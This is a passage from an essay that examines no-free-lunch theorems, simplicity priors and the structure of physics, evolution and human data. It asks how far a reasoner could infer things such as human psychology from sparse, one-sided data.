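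The no-free-lunch objection relies on the assumption that every world is equally probable, which is a poor description of the one we live in. This is a good reason to reject the objection as it stands. If the theorems ruled out inference from sparse data, they would also rule out a doctor's diagnosis from a few symptoms. But some such theorems do impose limits in our universe. Arbital mentions the second law of thermodynamics, which can be seen as a no-free-lunch theorem and rules out perpetual motion machines. The second law applies here because its assumptions hold, as far as physicists know.

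The human example shows that some inference is possible, but gives little indication of how much. People are good at reading other people, but they draw on human brains and a lifetime of human company. A machine with some engineering drawings and no experience of people would have neither. Byrnes is right that the theorem allows his imagined AI that prints brilliant papers, but it would equally allow a reasoner that deduces a stranger's name from a pebble. That reasoner would fail because the pebble and the name share no information.

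Yudkowsky repeats to Chollet his point about the supernova, that a learner that needs some experience doesn't necessarily need a lot. It would be just as wrong to conclude that very little is enough just because no theorem shows that a lot is necessary.

The same issue was central to a dispute about evolution. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher in the intelligent-design movement, argued in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch* that evolution is a kind of search, and that searches do no better than chance on average. He concluded that mutation and selection could not have produced complex organisms unless some intelligence had fitted the problem to the search.

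That average covers every possible way of assigning fitness to genomes, and nearly all of these are noise. Streeter (2003), writing about programs that imitate evolution in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, shows that the theorem would require changing one gene to affect fitness as much, on average, as replacing the whole genome with a random one. A human baby has roughly 70 new mutations among billions of letters of DNA. If this condition held for people, the baby would be no more likely to survive than a creature built from random letters. In his book, Dembski also asks where the orderly link between genes and fitness came from, but that question gives no reason to think that evolution could not use the link.

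### Unequal weights

The oatmeal example from the previous section shows how the arithmetic changes when the weights change. A learner has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl, and every hot one was tasty and every cold one was not. The two untried kinds, one hot and one cold, could each be tasty or not, so four possibilities remain for the full set of eight. Under the uniform prior, each of the four had a probability of 1/256 before the tastings.

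Now suppose the learner begins with a simplicity prior that gives the rule "hot bowls are tasty" a probability of 1/8 and each of the other three possibilities 1/256 as before. (The 252 functions that the tastings rule out share the rest.) These numbers are only illustrative. After the six tastings, the probability of the simple rule is

(1/8) / (1/8 + 3/256) = 32/35,

or about 91%. The other three have 1/35 each. The table shows how many of the two untried kinds each learner gets right.

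| Truth about the two untried kinds | Probability after the tastings | Best-fitting rule | Worst-fitting rule | Always "tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hot one is tasty | 32/35 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both are tasty | 1/35 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the cold one is tasty | 1/35 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither is tasty | 1/35 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected accuracy | | 94% | 6% | 50% |

With equal weights, all three learners scored 50%. Each row has the same number of correct answers as before, and only the probabilities have changed. The best-fitting rule still gets both kinds wrong in the world where only the cold bowl is tasty.

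The tastings only eliminated the other 252 functions. The simple rule's advantage over its three remaining rivals came from the prior, and it was 32 times as probable as each of them both before and after the tastings. If the prior had given the simple rule 1/64 instead of 1/8, its final probability would have been 57%. Someone who accepts the structured-world reply therefore still has to say how strongly the prior favours the truth.

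### Proofs for simple functions

Streeter proved in 2003, by counting programs, that the equality between search methods fails for functions with short descriptions. Suppose a company has 1,000 drilling sites and the oil lies under the first 500. A short program can print this map, so the map belongs to the family of maps that some program of at most 900 bits, about 110 characters of text, can print. Shuffling the sites gives about 2⁹⁹⁵ different maps with 500 oil sites. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ such programs, so they cannot print every shuffled map. The family is therefore not closed under permutation, and search methods do not all perform equally on it.

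This argument holds for realistic problems by a wide margin. For functions that assign an 8-bit score to each 256-bit input, Streeter calculates that the equality cannot hold unless one allows descriptions of roughly 10⁷⁸ bits, which is about one bit for every 100 of the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe.

He makes a similar counting argument for a simplicity prior. Equality would require every shuffled version of a map to be as probable as the original. If the map of the first 500 sites has a 100-bit program, the prior gives it a probability of at least 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Probabilities add up to no more than one, so at most 2¹⁰⁰ maps can be that probable, and nearly all of the 2⁹⁹⁵ shuffled versions must be less probable.

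Streeter acknowledges that this establishes little. He shows that some method must do better than another by some measure, but not that any method beats random search or that anybody would use that measure. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) settled part of this in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, using a measure people care about, the number of tries needed to find the best option. They proved that a simplicity prior gives some methods an advantage, but that no method a computer could run does much better than random search.

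A simplicity prior offers little help to a searcher. For any drilling program, there is a map on which the only oil is under the site that the program drills last. This map has a short description, so the prior gives it a noticeable probability, and the program does as badly as possible on it.

The results are more favorable for prediction. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, by Lattimore and Hutter, contains two results. In the first, the number of unseen cases stays fixed while the total number of cases grows. The rule "always yes" keeps a fixed share of the probability as the total grows, because its description does not get longer. A learner that answers yes after seeing only yes does better than chance when this rule holds and can match chance on average otherwise, so its average error falls below one half. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak"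 because the error may be only slightly below one half.

Their second result, which is more useful, concerns a learner that always adopts the simplest function consistent with its examples. Suppose there are ten million possible inputs, the true rule takes 100 bits to describe, and the learner sees the right answers for a random 1% of the inputs. Their formula then limits the learner's error on the remaining inputs to roughly 1%, even after allowing several hundred bits for its fixed terms. No computer can run this learner exactly, because it would have to find the shortest description of every candidate, but ordinary compression programs can approximate it.

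This guarantee depends on which examples the learner sees. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, where the right answer is the first bit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, the answer is always 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. If coin tosses decide which strings it sees, it will very probably find the true rule.

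A reasoner with physics data and a question about human psychology is closer to the first case, because its examples come from one part of the world and its question is about another. It can carry over the regularities that hold in both parts, such as the laws of physics, but for the rest, a preference for simplicity can lead it to a confident mistake. Lattimore and Hutter think even the best learner would be unlikely to do well without good training data. Their paper supports the claim that learning is possible in a structured world, but gives much less support to the claim that sparse and one-sided data are enough.

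### Between random and orderly

The textbook's worst-case theorem describes a learner that has seen fewer than half of the possible inputs, all of them equally common. Real data are usually less even. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, adapt the theorem by replacing the number of possible inputs with an effective number, which depends on how unevenly the inputs occur. If the inputs have probabilities *q*, the effective number is

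(Σ *q*^α)^(1/(1−α)),

where α is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how much the rare inputs count. The natural logarithm of this number is the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy.

If a café has 1,001 possible orders and all are equally common, the effective number of orders is 1,001. If 99% of customers order the same coffee and the other 1,000 orders share the remaining 1% equally, the effective number is about 17 when α is 1/2. Randomness raises the effective number. For example, replacing the correct labels in a set of labelled photographs with random picks from ten labels increases it tenfold.

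Suzuki and Wang prove two things about this number. First, if a learner has many times that number of examples, its error on new cases will probably be close to its error on the examples, however large the model is, provided that its training involves no randomness and the order of the examples doesn't affect it. Second, if one knows only that the effective number is at most some limit, and the learner has no more than half that limit in examples, then in some world it does as badly as in the textbook theorem. The proof uses a world where the inputs are spread evenly over twice as many cases as there are examples, so it does not show that uneven data like the café's would need that many examples.

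This version covers everything from data with no regularity in which cases occur to data where a few cases occur repeatedly. But it is a worst-case result about how often inputs occur, and it includes no prior over the functions that connect inputs to answers. Uneven data make learning easier largely because new cases repeat old ones, which doesn't help a reasoner that has only physics data and must answer a question about people. The theorem is also hard to apply to real problems because, as Suzuki and Wang note, reliably estimating the Rényi entropy would take at least as much data as learning successfully.

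## How much structure do physics, evolution and human artifacts have?

Premise 2 of the structured-world reply, that our world has regularities, is easy to accept but too weak to establish much by itself. A reasoner with sparse data needs regularities strong enough to rule out nearly all the answers consistent with its data. The evidence on how strong the regularities are differs for physical laws, living things, and the things people make and record.

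### Laws that need few numbers

A row of 20 compass needles, each pointing up or down, has 2²⁰ possible arrangements, or about a million. Physicists assign an energy to each arrangement, and arrangements with higher energy are rarer. If an arbitrary rule gave each arrangement an energy unrelated to the others, stating the rule would take about a million numbers, and knowing half of them would not help anyone guess the rest.

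Real laws are far shorter. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, trace this to low order, locality and symmetry. Low order means that only a few things interact at a time. If the 20 needles interact only in pairs, the rule needs 211 numbers, one for the row as a whole, one for each needle and one for each of the 190 pairs. Locality means that things directly affect only their neighbours, so only the 19 neighbouring pairs count and the rule needs 40 numbers. Symmetry here means that the law is the same all along the row, so one number serves for every needle and another for every neighbouring pair. With the number for the row as a whole, the rule needs three.

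| Kind of law | Numbers needed for 20 needles | Numbers needed for 300 needles |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 1,048,576 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Pairs only | 211 | 45,151 |
| Neighbouring pairs only | 40 | 600 |
| Neighbouring pairs, same law everywhere | 3 | 3 |

An arbitrary law for how often each arrangement of 300 needles occurs would need more numbers than there are atoms in the universe. The shortest kind of law needs only three. An observer can estimate them from one long row, then predict how often any arrangement will occur in other rows governed by the same law.

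The laws of fundamental physics are also short. According to Lin and colleagues, no term in the energy function of the standard model of particle physics multiplies more than four quantities together, and the theory has 32 adjustable numbers. The approximations physicists use for light, fluids and magnets also multiply only a few quantities together, partly because more complicated interactions tend to fade when one observes only large-scale quantities. Small neural networks can compute laws of this kind, since four artificial neurons are enough to multiply two numbers as accurately as one likes.

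Short laws also allow inference from effects back to remote causes. About ten cosmological numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determined the pattern of ripples in the early universe, which shaped the microwave radiation that the Planck satellite recorded. The successive stages from cause to recording contain roughly 10, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10⁹ and 10¹² numbers. Cosmologists infer the first ten from the trillion recorded, so they learn about something far removed from their data, but they have abundant data to work with.

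Simple laws give simple-looking data only if one observes the right quantities. If one discards some of the variables, or records a complicated function of them, Lin and colleagues say the result is generally "a mess". They expect drawings, text and music to be more complex than simple physical systems but much closer to natural data than to random functions. That is plausible, but they don't measure it, so their paper is much better evidence about physics than about human artifacts.

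### Why random mutation favours symmetry

Living things owe some of their order to the fact that chance acts on the instructions for building them. A monkey typing at random needs 1,000 correct keystrokes in a row to produce a particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, 21 correct keystrokes are enough to produce 0101… to the same length, because the program *print "01" 500 times;* has 21 characters.

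Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, apply this to genomes. A symmetrical structure can reuse the same instruction for several of its parts, so fewer letters of the genome have to be exactly right and many more genomes will build it. Random mutation therefore produces symmetrical structures more often, and natural selection can choose only among the forms that mutation produces. In their formula, the probability that a random genome builds a form *p* is at most

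2^(−*aK*(*p*) − *b*),

where *K*(*p*) is an estimate of the form's complexity and *a* and *b* are constants for the system in question. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling by the same factor. The formula sets no floor, so a simple form can still be rare.

They tested the idea in a simulation where genomes specified square tiles with edges that stick together in matching pairs. Every shape made of exactly 16 tiles had the same fitness, so selection could not favor one of them over another. The 17 most symmetrical shapes are little more than a millionth of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes, yet they made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

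The team then looked at real molecules. Many proteins work in clusters, and the team sorted 34,287 known clusters by how their parts bond. Among those with six parts, the most common were highly symmetrical and needed few distinct kinds of contact surface. RNA, a chain of chemical letters, folds back on itself so that some letters pair up. A chain of 30 letters has about three million possible pairing patterns, but a database of natural RNA contains only 17,603 of them. When the team folded random chains by computer, pattern frequencies correlated at 0.71 with those in the database. For chains of 100 letters, grouped into broad shapes, the correlation was 0.92.

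The RNA result strongly supports the structured-world reply. Someone who had never seen a living cell could predict fairly well which RNA shapes are common in nature by computing how RNA folds and reasoning a little about chance.

A later study indicates how much such a bias could help a guesser. Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis (2026), in *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly*, drew a billion random sets of sticking rules for cubes. Of the rule sets that reliably built a 20-cube shape, about 1 in 30 built the only such shape with all the symmetries of a cube, and half built one of 29 shapes. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to join 20 cubes, so singling out one takes about 47 yes/no questions. Half the time, someone who knew the 29 shapes would need only six, one to learn that the shape was among them and five to find it.

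The other half of the time, the shape would be one of the rarer, complex ones, which are each very unlikely but so numerous that together they can make up much of the total. Symmetry is also an imperfect guide to complexity. Four cubes in a line have the same symmetry as four in a square, but the line needs three kinds of cube and the square needs only one. Of the seven shapes that four cubes can make, the square came up most often and the line least often.

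Mutation does not always push towards simplicity. *Mutational biases favor complexity increases in protein interaction networks after gene duplication* (2024) describes the opposite tendency. Johnston and colleagues themselves expect their argument to weaken for traits that depend on many genes, where mutation may produce variation more evenly in all directions. When Ocklenburg and Mundorf raised the asymmetry of brains, Johnston and his co-authors agreed in their *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022) that it could have advantages, and added that complex and asymmetric structures occur at every scale of life. They had chosen small systems because these allow a comparison of what evolved with what could have evolved but did not. Nobody has a list of possible minds that would allow the same comparison, and differences between human minds typically involve many genes, so this evidence is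 only weakly relevant to human psychology.

*Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) compared the silhouettes of 944 whole organisms, from bacteria to trees, with 15,389 artificial shapes. Measured by density and unevenness, living forms fill about 0.04% of the range, though the exact figure depends on which artificial shapes the researchers drew. They attribute this narrow spread to metabolism and physical forces as well as to the bias towards simple forms. Surface tension makes spheres stable among the smallest organisms, and gravity favours branching among the largest land organisms. A reasoner that knew the physics and an organism's size could therefore rule out many body shapes without a theory of mutation.

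### Compressing what people made

No theory gives the length of the shortest instructions that could produce a human record, but compression gives an upper limit. If a program can shrink a file and restore it, the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the shrunken file plus that of the restoring program. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Goldblum and colleagues, applies this to a large collection of Amazon reviews, which compressed to 393.2 megabytes. The same data compressed to 836.7 megabytes after random shuffling, which shows that much of the saving came from the order of the text. Speech recordings showed a much smaller gain, compressing to 8.36 gigabytes, against 9.69 after shuffling. The chance that random data of the same size would compress as well as the reviews did is less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987.

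The same method can measure how predictable answers are. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 50,000 photographs, and the sender has to transmit which of ten categories each belongs to. Sending each label directly takes 3.32 bits, or about 166,000 bits in total. If both parties have the same model, which gives every category a probability, they can agree on a code in which a label with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. Say the model always gives one category 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. A label takes 0.15 bits if the model's guess is right and about 6.5 if it is wrong. If the model is right for 95% of the photographs, all the labels take about 23,000 bits.

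The sender must also transmit the model, so in this example the method saves bits only if the model's description takes less than the remaining 143,000 bits. Goldblum and colleagues therefore trained networks with very short descriptions. Even counting the description, they compressed the labels of most of the tabular (spreadsheet-like) datasets they tried, and of two standard collections of photographs, to far fewer bits than sending the labels directly would take.

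They also proved a no-free-lunch theorem about compression. Suppose chance alone assigns each of *n* cases one of *C* labels, all equally likely. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that takes *K* bits to describe must spend, on average, at least

log₂ *C* − (*K* + 2 log₂ *K* + log₂(1/δ) + *c*)/*n*

bits per label, where *c* is a small constant that depends on the programming language. For a million labels decided by coin tosses and a model of 10,000 bits, that is about 0.99 bits per label, when blind guessing costs one bit. The proof counts programs. There are fewer than 2^(*k*+1) programs of at most *k* bits, so hardly any list of random labels has a description much shorter than the list itself, and a short model that predicted the labels well would provide one.

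The theorem also provides a test for structure. If a short model predicts a long list of labels well, the list is almost certainly not random. The test needs a lot of data. The code for the network and the decompression took about 2.5 kilobytes, or 20,000 bits, not counting the network's trained weights. With ten-way labels, even a perfect model would need about 6,000 examples to save that many bits. A reasoner with sparse data might therefore be unable to confirm structure this way, even in a highly structured world.

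The most surprising experiment used networks built for pictures, which assume that neighbouring pixels belong together. Goldblum and colleagues turned the rows of ordinary tables, including data on clicks and airline delays, into small images with one column per pixel. Neighbouring pixels then had no special connection, but the networks still predicted well. The researchers explain this by the networks' preference for functions with short descriptions, and they support the explanation with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases is at most the error on the training cases plus

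√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

If a network takes 10,000 bits to describe and gets 10% of a million training cases wrong, then with 99% confidence it will get less than 16% of new cases wrong. On the tabular data, this limit was close to the measured error.

The guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old, so it doesn't cover someone who has physics data and a question about people. It also holds for any prior fixed in advance. A preference for long-winded functions would come with an equally good guarantee if those functions happened to fit the data. Modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases, and researchers tend to explain this by a built-in preference for simplicity. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual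 function with success on new cases, and they think the word "simplicity" makes an unargued assumption look like a familiar principle. The guaranteed error for the tables was low only because functions with short descriptions fitted the training cases well, and we can learn how often they do only from data.

In another test, a single learner did well with both small and large amounts of data. A small image network scored 93.8% on a small photo collection and 69.8% on a much larger one, while a large network scored 72.0% and 81.1%. Goldblum and colleagues combined the two, with a penalty for relying on the larger network, and the combination scored 93.9% and 81.1%. On a third collection, it scored about three percentage points below the small network. This is modest evidence against the idea that every problem needs its own specialized learner.

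Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the networks have a useful bias before they have seen any data. They generated sequences of zeros and ones with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, both trained and with random weights. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that reproduces it when repeated. In sequences of ten, the untrained models produced simple patterns such as 0101010101 exponentially more often than complex ones. For sequences of 100, the mean complexity was 98.36 when every sequence was equally likely, about 98.00 for the untrained models, and 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34 for three sizes of trained model.

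With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the untrained models and chance is statistically clear but tiny. The untrained design lowered the mean complexity by about a third of a point, while training on human-written text lowered it by 37 to 52 points. The experiment therefore supports a weak bias towards simplicity in the networks themselves, and a strong one only after training on human data.

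### How people choose the data

All this evidence about human records comes from datasets that people chose to collect and keep. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, notes that data collection in the field has followed no established theoretical framework, so nobody knows what wider population of problems the popular datasets represent.

Some benchmarks select datasets by whether models can learn from them. *OmniTabBench* (2026), a benchmark of tabular problems, aimed to exclude datasets that were too easy or too hard. It kept a dataset only if at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which cut the collection from 3,847 to 3,030. *TabArena* (2025) started with 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented realistic problems practitioners would want to solve. People rarely compile a table to predict something unrelated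 to its contents, so most unlearnable problems never reach a benchmark.

Selection can also hide structure, as when *OmniTabBench* excluded its easiest datasets. But it cannot produce as much structure as Goldblum and colleagues found, because searching a million random datasets for the most compressible one would be expected to save only about 20 bits. The datasets people use are highly ordered, but we can't estimate from their order how many of the questions one might ask have answers that a learner could find.

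The exclusions matter most for sparse data. *Beyond IID* (2026) went back to datasets that earlier benchmarks had rejected, including very small ones and ones with cases ordered in time or divided into groups, where new cases may differ systematically from old ones. A reasoner that had to work out facts about people from engineering drawings would face extreme versions of both problems, so success on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence that it would manage.

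### Accidents within the order

Even complete knowledge of the laws leaves much undetermined. Suppose every needle in a long row matches its neighbour 90% of the time. Three numbers specify this law, but they don't determine how any particular row is arranged. Given the needle before it, each needle after the first adds about 0.47 bits of information, so describing a row of 1,000 takes about 470 bits. Someone who sees one needle can guess the next with 90% accuracy, the one ten places along with 55%, and the one twenty places along with 51%.

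A reasoner with a perfectly matched prior would know the law but still do barely better than chance at twenty places. The advantage in premise 3 of the structured-world reply can therefore fade quickly with distance from the data.

Some outcomes are accidents even when the underlying laws are perfectly symmetrical. A pencil balanced on its point will fall, but the laws of motion favour no direction, so stating where it fell to the nearest degree takes about 8.5 bits that can't be derived from those laws. Biologists call lasting outcomes of this kind frozen accidents, and *Symmetry–simplicity, broken symmetry–complexity* treats evolution as their richest source. Lin and colleagues point out that a very short instruction, such as one to generate a billion random bits, can have an output with far more information than the instruction. People also make some artifacts look random on purpose, such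 as well-encrypted messages, which have almost no pattern that an outsider could use.

A compressible dataset can have the same kind of gap. A town register, for example, might list every resident's street, postcode and birthday. The postcode follows from the street, so the register compresses well, and a learner that has seen part of it could fill in missing postcodes almost perfectly. It couldn't fill in missing birthdays, each of which still takes about 8.5 bits after compression. The compressed size of the whole register doesn't show which entries a reasoner could work out and which it would have to be told.

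## Does the assumption of structure need a justification of its own?

Our evidence that the world is structured comes from observation, such as laws that have held so far and RNA shapes that biologists have catalogued. Using it to predict something new assumes that the structure extends to unobserved cases, which is the step Hume questioned. A defender of the no-free-lunch objection can therefore grant that the world has looked orderly and still ask what justifies expecting order in the next case. If nothing does, the matched prior in premise 3 of the structured-world reply looks like a lucky guess.

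### As many priors against as for

Wolpert thinks that the structured-world reply, that the real world is not uniformly random, gives no reason on its own to prefer any learner, because a non-uniform prior can favour any of them. He makes this precise by averaging over priors instead of functions. If learner A does better than learner B under some priors, B does correspondingly better under the others, and loosely speaking there are as many priors of one kind as of the other.

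In the oatmeal example, the simplicity prior gave "hot bowls are tasty" a probability of 1/8, and the best-fitting rule was right about 94% of the time on the two untried bowls. The mirror prior swaps the answers for those two bowls. It gives 1/8 to a function that agrees with all six tastings but makes the untried cold bowl tasty and the untried hot bowl not tasty. Under this prior, the best-fitting rule is right 6% of the time and the worst-fitting rule 94%. Every prior has such a mirror image, so every learner averages 50% when all priors are treated alike.

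Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over priors instead of functions doesn't settle the question, because giving every prior equal weight also needs a justification. An even mixture of all priors is itself the uniform prior, so Wolpert's average over priors is equivalent to his average over functions. In his 1996 paper, Wolpert argued that the user of a learner must show that the true prior favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must justify the equal weights, since the equivalence of all learners depends on them. They also doubt that any objective probability distribution governs which learning problems people meet.

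Wolpert is still right that "the world has structure" is too vague to support an inference, because the mirror prior is exactly as far from uniform as the original. A reasoner needs a prior that favours the structure that actually exists.

### Learning to learn

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a no-free-lunch theorem also applies to choosing between the two priors by experience. It applies even though rules like "hot bowls are tasty" have served people well on countless earlier problems and nobody has had such success with the mirror image.

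A hypothetical company drills ten oil fields in turn, each with eight sites, and learns the complete map of a field before moving on. Each site either has oil or doesn't, so a field has 256 possible maps. In the first nine fields, the oil always lay in one unbroken stretch, so a bias towards unbroken stretches would have done well nine times. Those nine maps are consistent with 256 series, one for each possible map of the tenth field. If every series of ten maps is given equal prior probability, the tenth field is as likely to have any particular scattered map as any particular unbroken one.

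In general, suppose there are *N* problems, each with *n* inputs and *k* possible answers per input, and a learner has seen the full solutions to *m* of them. The remaining problems have *k*^((*N*−*m*)*n*) possible combinations of solutions, and each possible solution to the next problem occurs in exactly *k*^((*N*−*m*−1)*n*) of them. The proof is the original counting argument with whole problems in place of single inputs. If one numbers the 256 maps, "which map does field ten have?" is an ordinary question with 256 possible answers.

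Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test the common view that evolution gave us our inductive biases. Each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Each day brings one number, and only the creatures whose function returns that number unchanged survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11. If the first generation contained every function in equal proportion, one creature in 19 survives each day. When the fourth day brings a new number, one in 19 of the remaining creatures survives, so three days of selection have not improved the population's chances.

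The survivors do better than chance only if functions that are easy to build, such as "return the same number", were more common from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of real life, because molecules form simple mechanisms more readily than complicated ones.

Like the original theorem, this one depends on equal weights, here assigned to every series of problems. It shows that a reasoner's first expectation of order cannot come from experience, but not that experience is worthless to a reasoner who already has such an expectation. So although Goldblum and colleagues documented the success of simplicity across many datasets, that success cannot be the ultimate reason for trusting simplicity on the next one.

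### Simple in which language?

One could assume a preference for simplicity without justifying it from experience, but then one has to say what counts as simple. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with arithmetic modulo 19, which works like a clock with 19 hours numbered 0 to 18, so that 18 + 1 is 0. An unknown function maps each hour to an hour. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the problem is to predict where it maps 0.

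About 288 quintillion functions agree with the three observations, and each possible answer for 0 comes from the same number of them. Most people would choose *f*(*x*) = *x* and answer 0. But the function

*f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) = *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9

also fits, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it gives 9.

The cubic belongs to a family of 361 functions, those of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, and there are also 361 straight lines. The guarantees of learning theory are the same for both families. A statistician might instead place the cubic among the 130,321 polynomials of this kind up to the third degree, and object that a family that large is more likely to contain a function that fits the data by accident. The smaller family looks contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues built it after seeing the observations, but this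 explains only how they found it. A person without our taste for straight lines would have no reason to start with them instead.

How simple a function looks depends on the notation. Someone who records every value as its difference from the curve *x*³ − 4*x*² would write the cubic as the straight line −6*x* + 9, and would write *f*(*x*) = *x* as −*x*³ + 4*x*² + *x*. Low degree can also be a poor guide in ordinary notation. "Round down to the nearest ten" is a short rule in English, but a learner that prefers low-degree polynomials would get it badly wrong.

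Learning theory gives a reason to prefer simple families of rules, rather than simple individual rules, as Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*. When a family has low VC dimension, fewer examples are enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best one in the family. But the best one may still be poor, so prior knowledge of the problem has to limit how far one simplifies.

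The VC dimension does not distinguish sensible families of rules from absurd ones either. The door-frame rules, "everyone above a certain height bumps their head", have dimension one. Reversing the answer for everybody born on a Tuesday makes the rules absurd, but the dimension is still one. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that reversals of this kind never change it.

Kolmogorov complexity limits how much description length depends on the choice of language, but this settles little when data are sparse. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translation program, so description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that for two languages fixed in advance, the difference per bit of data vanishes as the data grow. For a particular record, however, a suitable choice of languages can make the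 difference as large as one likes. A 1,000-bit translation program hardly matters to a reasoner with a billion bits of data, but a reasoner with 500 bits could reach opposite conclusions in the two languages. The no-free-lunch objection concerns exactly such sparse data.

### Counting orderly worlds

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2015 that induction is justified because the sequences of events on which it does well far outnumber those on which it does badly. Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, shows that this is false of any particular way of doing induction. Over ten yes/no events, a rule that always predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far gets at least eight right in 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences. The same is true of a rule that always predicts the less common outcome, and of every other rule that must answer yes or no, for the same reason as in the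 example of the three mornings of oats.

People do not follow one rule, which makes White's claim tempting, but a scheme for choosing among rules is itself a rule, so the count applies to it too. The sequence 0101… defeats the majority rule at every step, though a person would soon notice the alternation. A rule that tracks blocks of two events would also detect it, but would fail at every step on 10011001…, which a rule for blocks of four gets right. No single rule can follow all these patterns, because they lead to contradictory predictions from the same past.

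Schurz leaves one version of White's claim open. He conjectures, but could not prove, that the sequences on which at least one inductive block rule does well are no more numerous than those on which at least one contrary rule does. A proof in White's favour would not help much, because no single rule succeeds on every sequence where some rule does.

White also let a predictor abstain when the past looks too disorderly. If an abstention scores half a point, like a random guess, cautious methods have fewer very good and very bad results, but their average is still 50%. In *Fool Me Once*, Barnett and Li (2017) also conclude that, given equal weights, induction is no more accurate than random guessing in the test cases White concentrates on.

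The result depends on what gets equal weight. If every sequence of ten coin tosses gets equal weight, ten heads has a probability of 1/1,024 and exactly five heads has 252/1,024. If every possible number of heads gets equal weight, each has a probability of 1/11, which leads to Laplace's rule and so to successful learning. In his paper on White, Schurz sees no objective way to decide which weighting is more natural.

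Wolpert reads Schurz's book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) as recommending the weighting by frequency, and objects that physics contradicts it. Physicists give equal weight to each arrangement of a magnet's atoms, and thousands of experiments support this. These experiments are good evidence about magnets, but a person who doubts induction cannot use evidence from experience to choose which weights to start with.

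### Following whatever has worked

Schurz argues that induction is the best anyone can do, without trying to prove that it will succeed. His method scores the past predictions of every prediction method a person has access to, then predicts a weighted average that gives more weight to the methods that have done better. He calls this meta-induction, since it applies induction to methods instead of events. In the long run, meta-induction does as well as the best available method, whatever happens, even if one of the methods belongs to a clairvoyant. Ordinary induction has been the most successful method so far, so people should rely on it. Schurz considers the argument not circular because the proof about the weighted average does not use induction.

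Wolpert accepts that such guarantees exist but denies that they solve Hume's problem. The weighted average, like every other method, predicts the next event with 50% accuracy when results are averaged over all possible futures. The guarantee concerns a head-to-head comparison, which can favour one method even when the averages are equal. Wolpert says that such a comparison is no reason to prefer a method by the usual Bayesian standards. He adds that the guarantee fits real science badly, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not change theories after every result.

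Schurz's method also needs scores to adjust its weights. A weather forecaster gets one every day, but a machine with some engineering drawings and a question about human psychology may never get feedback on whether any of its guesses about people was right. Without that feedback, Schurz's long-run guarantee is of little use to the machine.

### Good relative to a model

According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the demand for a general justification comes from a misleading picture of learning. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as something that makes predictions from data alone. Many standard methods also need a model, the set of rules or probabilities that the user considers plausible. A method can then be good relative to whatever model it receives.

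Cross-validation is one of their examples. Suppose a user has *n* examples and holds half of them back to choose among *m* methods. The expected error is then at most

√(ln *m* / *n*)

above that of the best method in the set. With ten methods and 1,000 examples, that is about five percentage points. Anti-cross-validation comes similarly close to the worst method. Relative to the chosen set there is thus a clear reason to prefer cross-validation, although Wolpert showed that neither is better on average over all possible truths. The results are compatible because, when there are many possible inputs, nearly all possible truths are noise, on which every method in the set is wrong about half the time. The best and the worst method are then almost equally bad, so it hardly matters which of them one comes close to.

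Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to a criticism of Hume by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature, just as it does not follow from everyone having a mother that one person is the mother of everyone. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample and expects the next to melt at the same temperature relies on a specific assumption about pure substances, and she can give evidence for it.

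Her evidence rests on earlier inductions, however, and those rest on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this threatens an endless regress, and that asking why anyone's model is right leads back to Hume's original problem of induction. They establish only that the theorems do not deepen that problem and are no reason to call all learning methods equally unjustified. Their view is also a difficulty for anyone who expects a machine to infer psychology from physics, since an excellent model of mechanics may contain nothing about what frightens people.

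### The best method within reach

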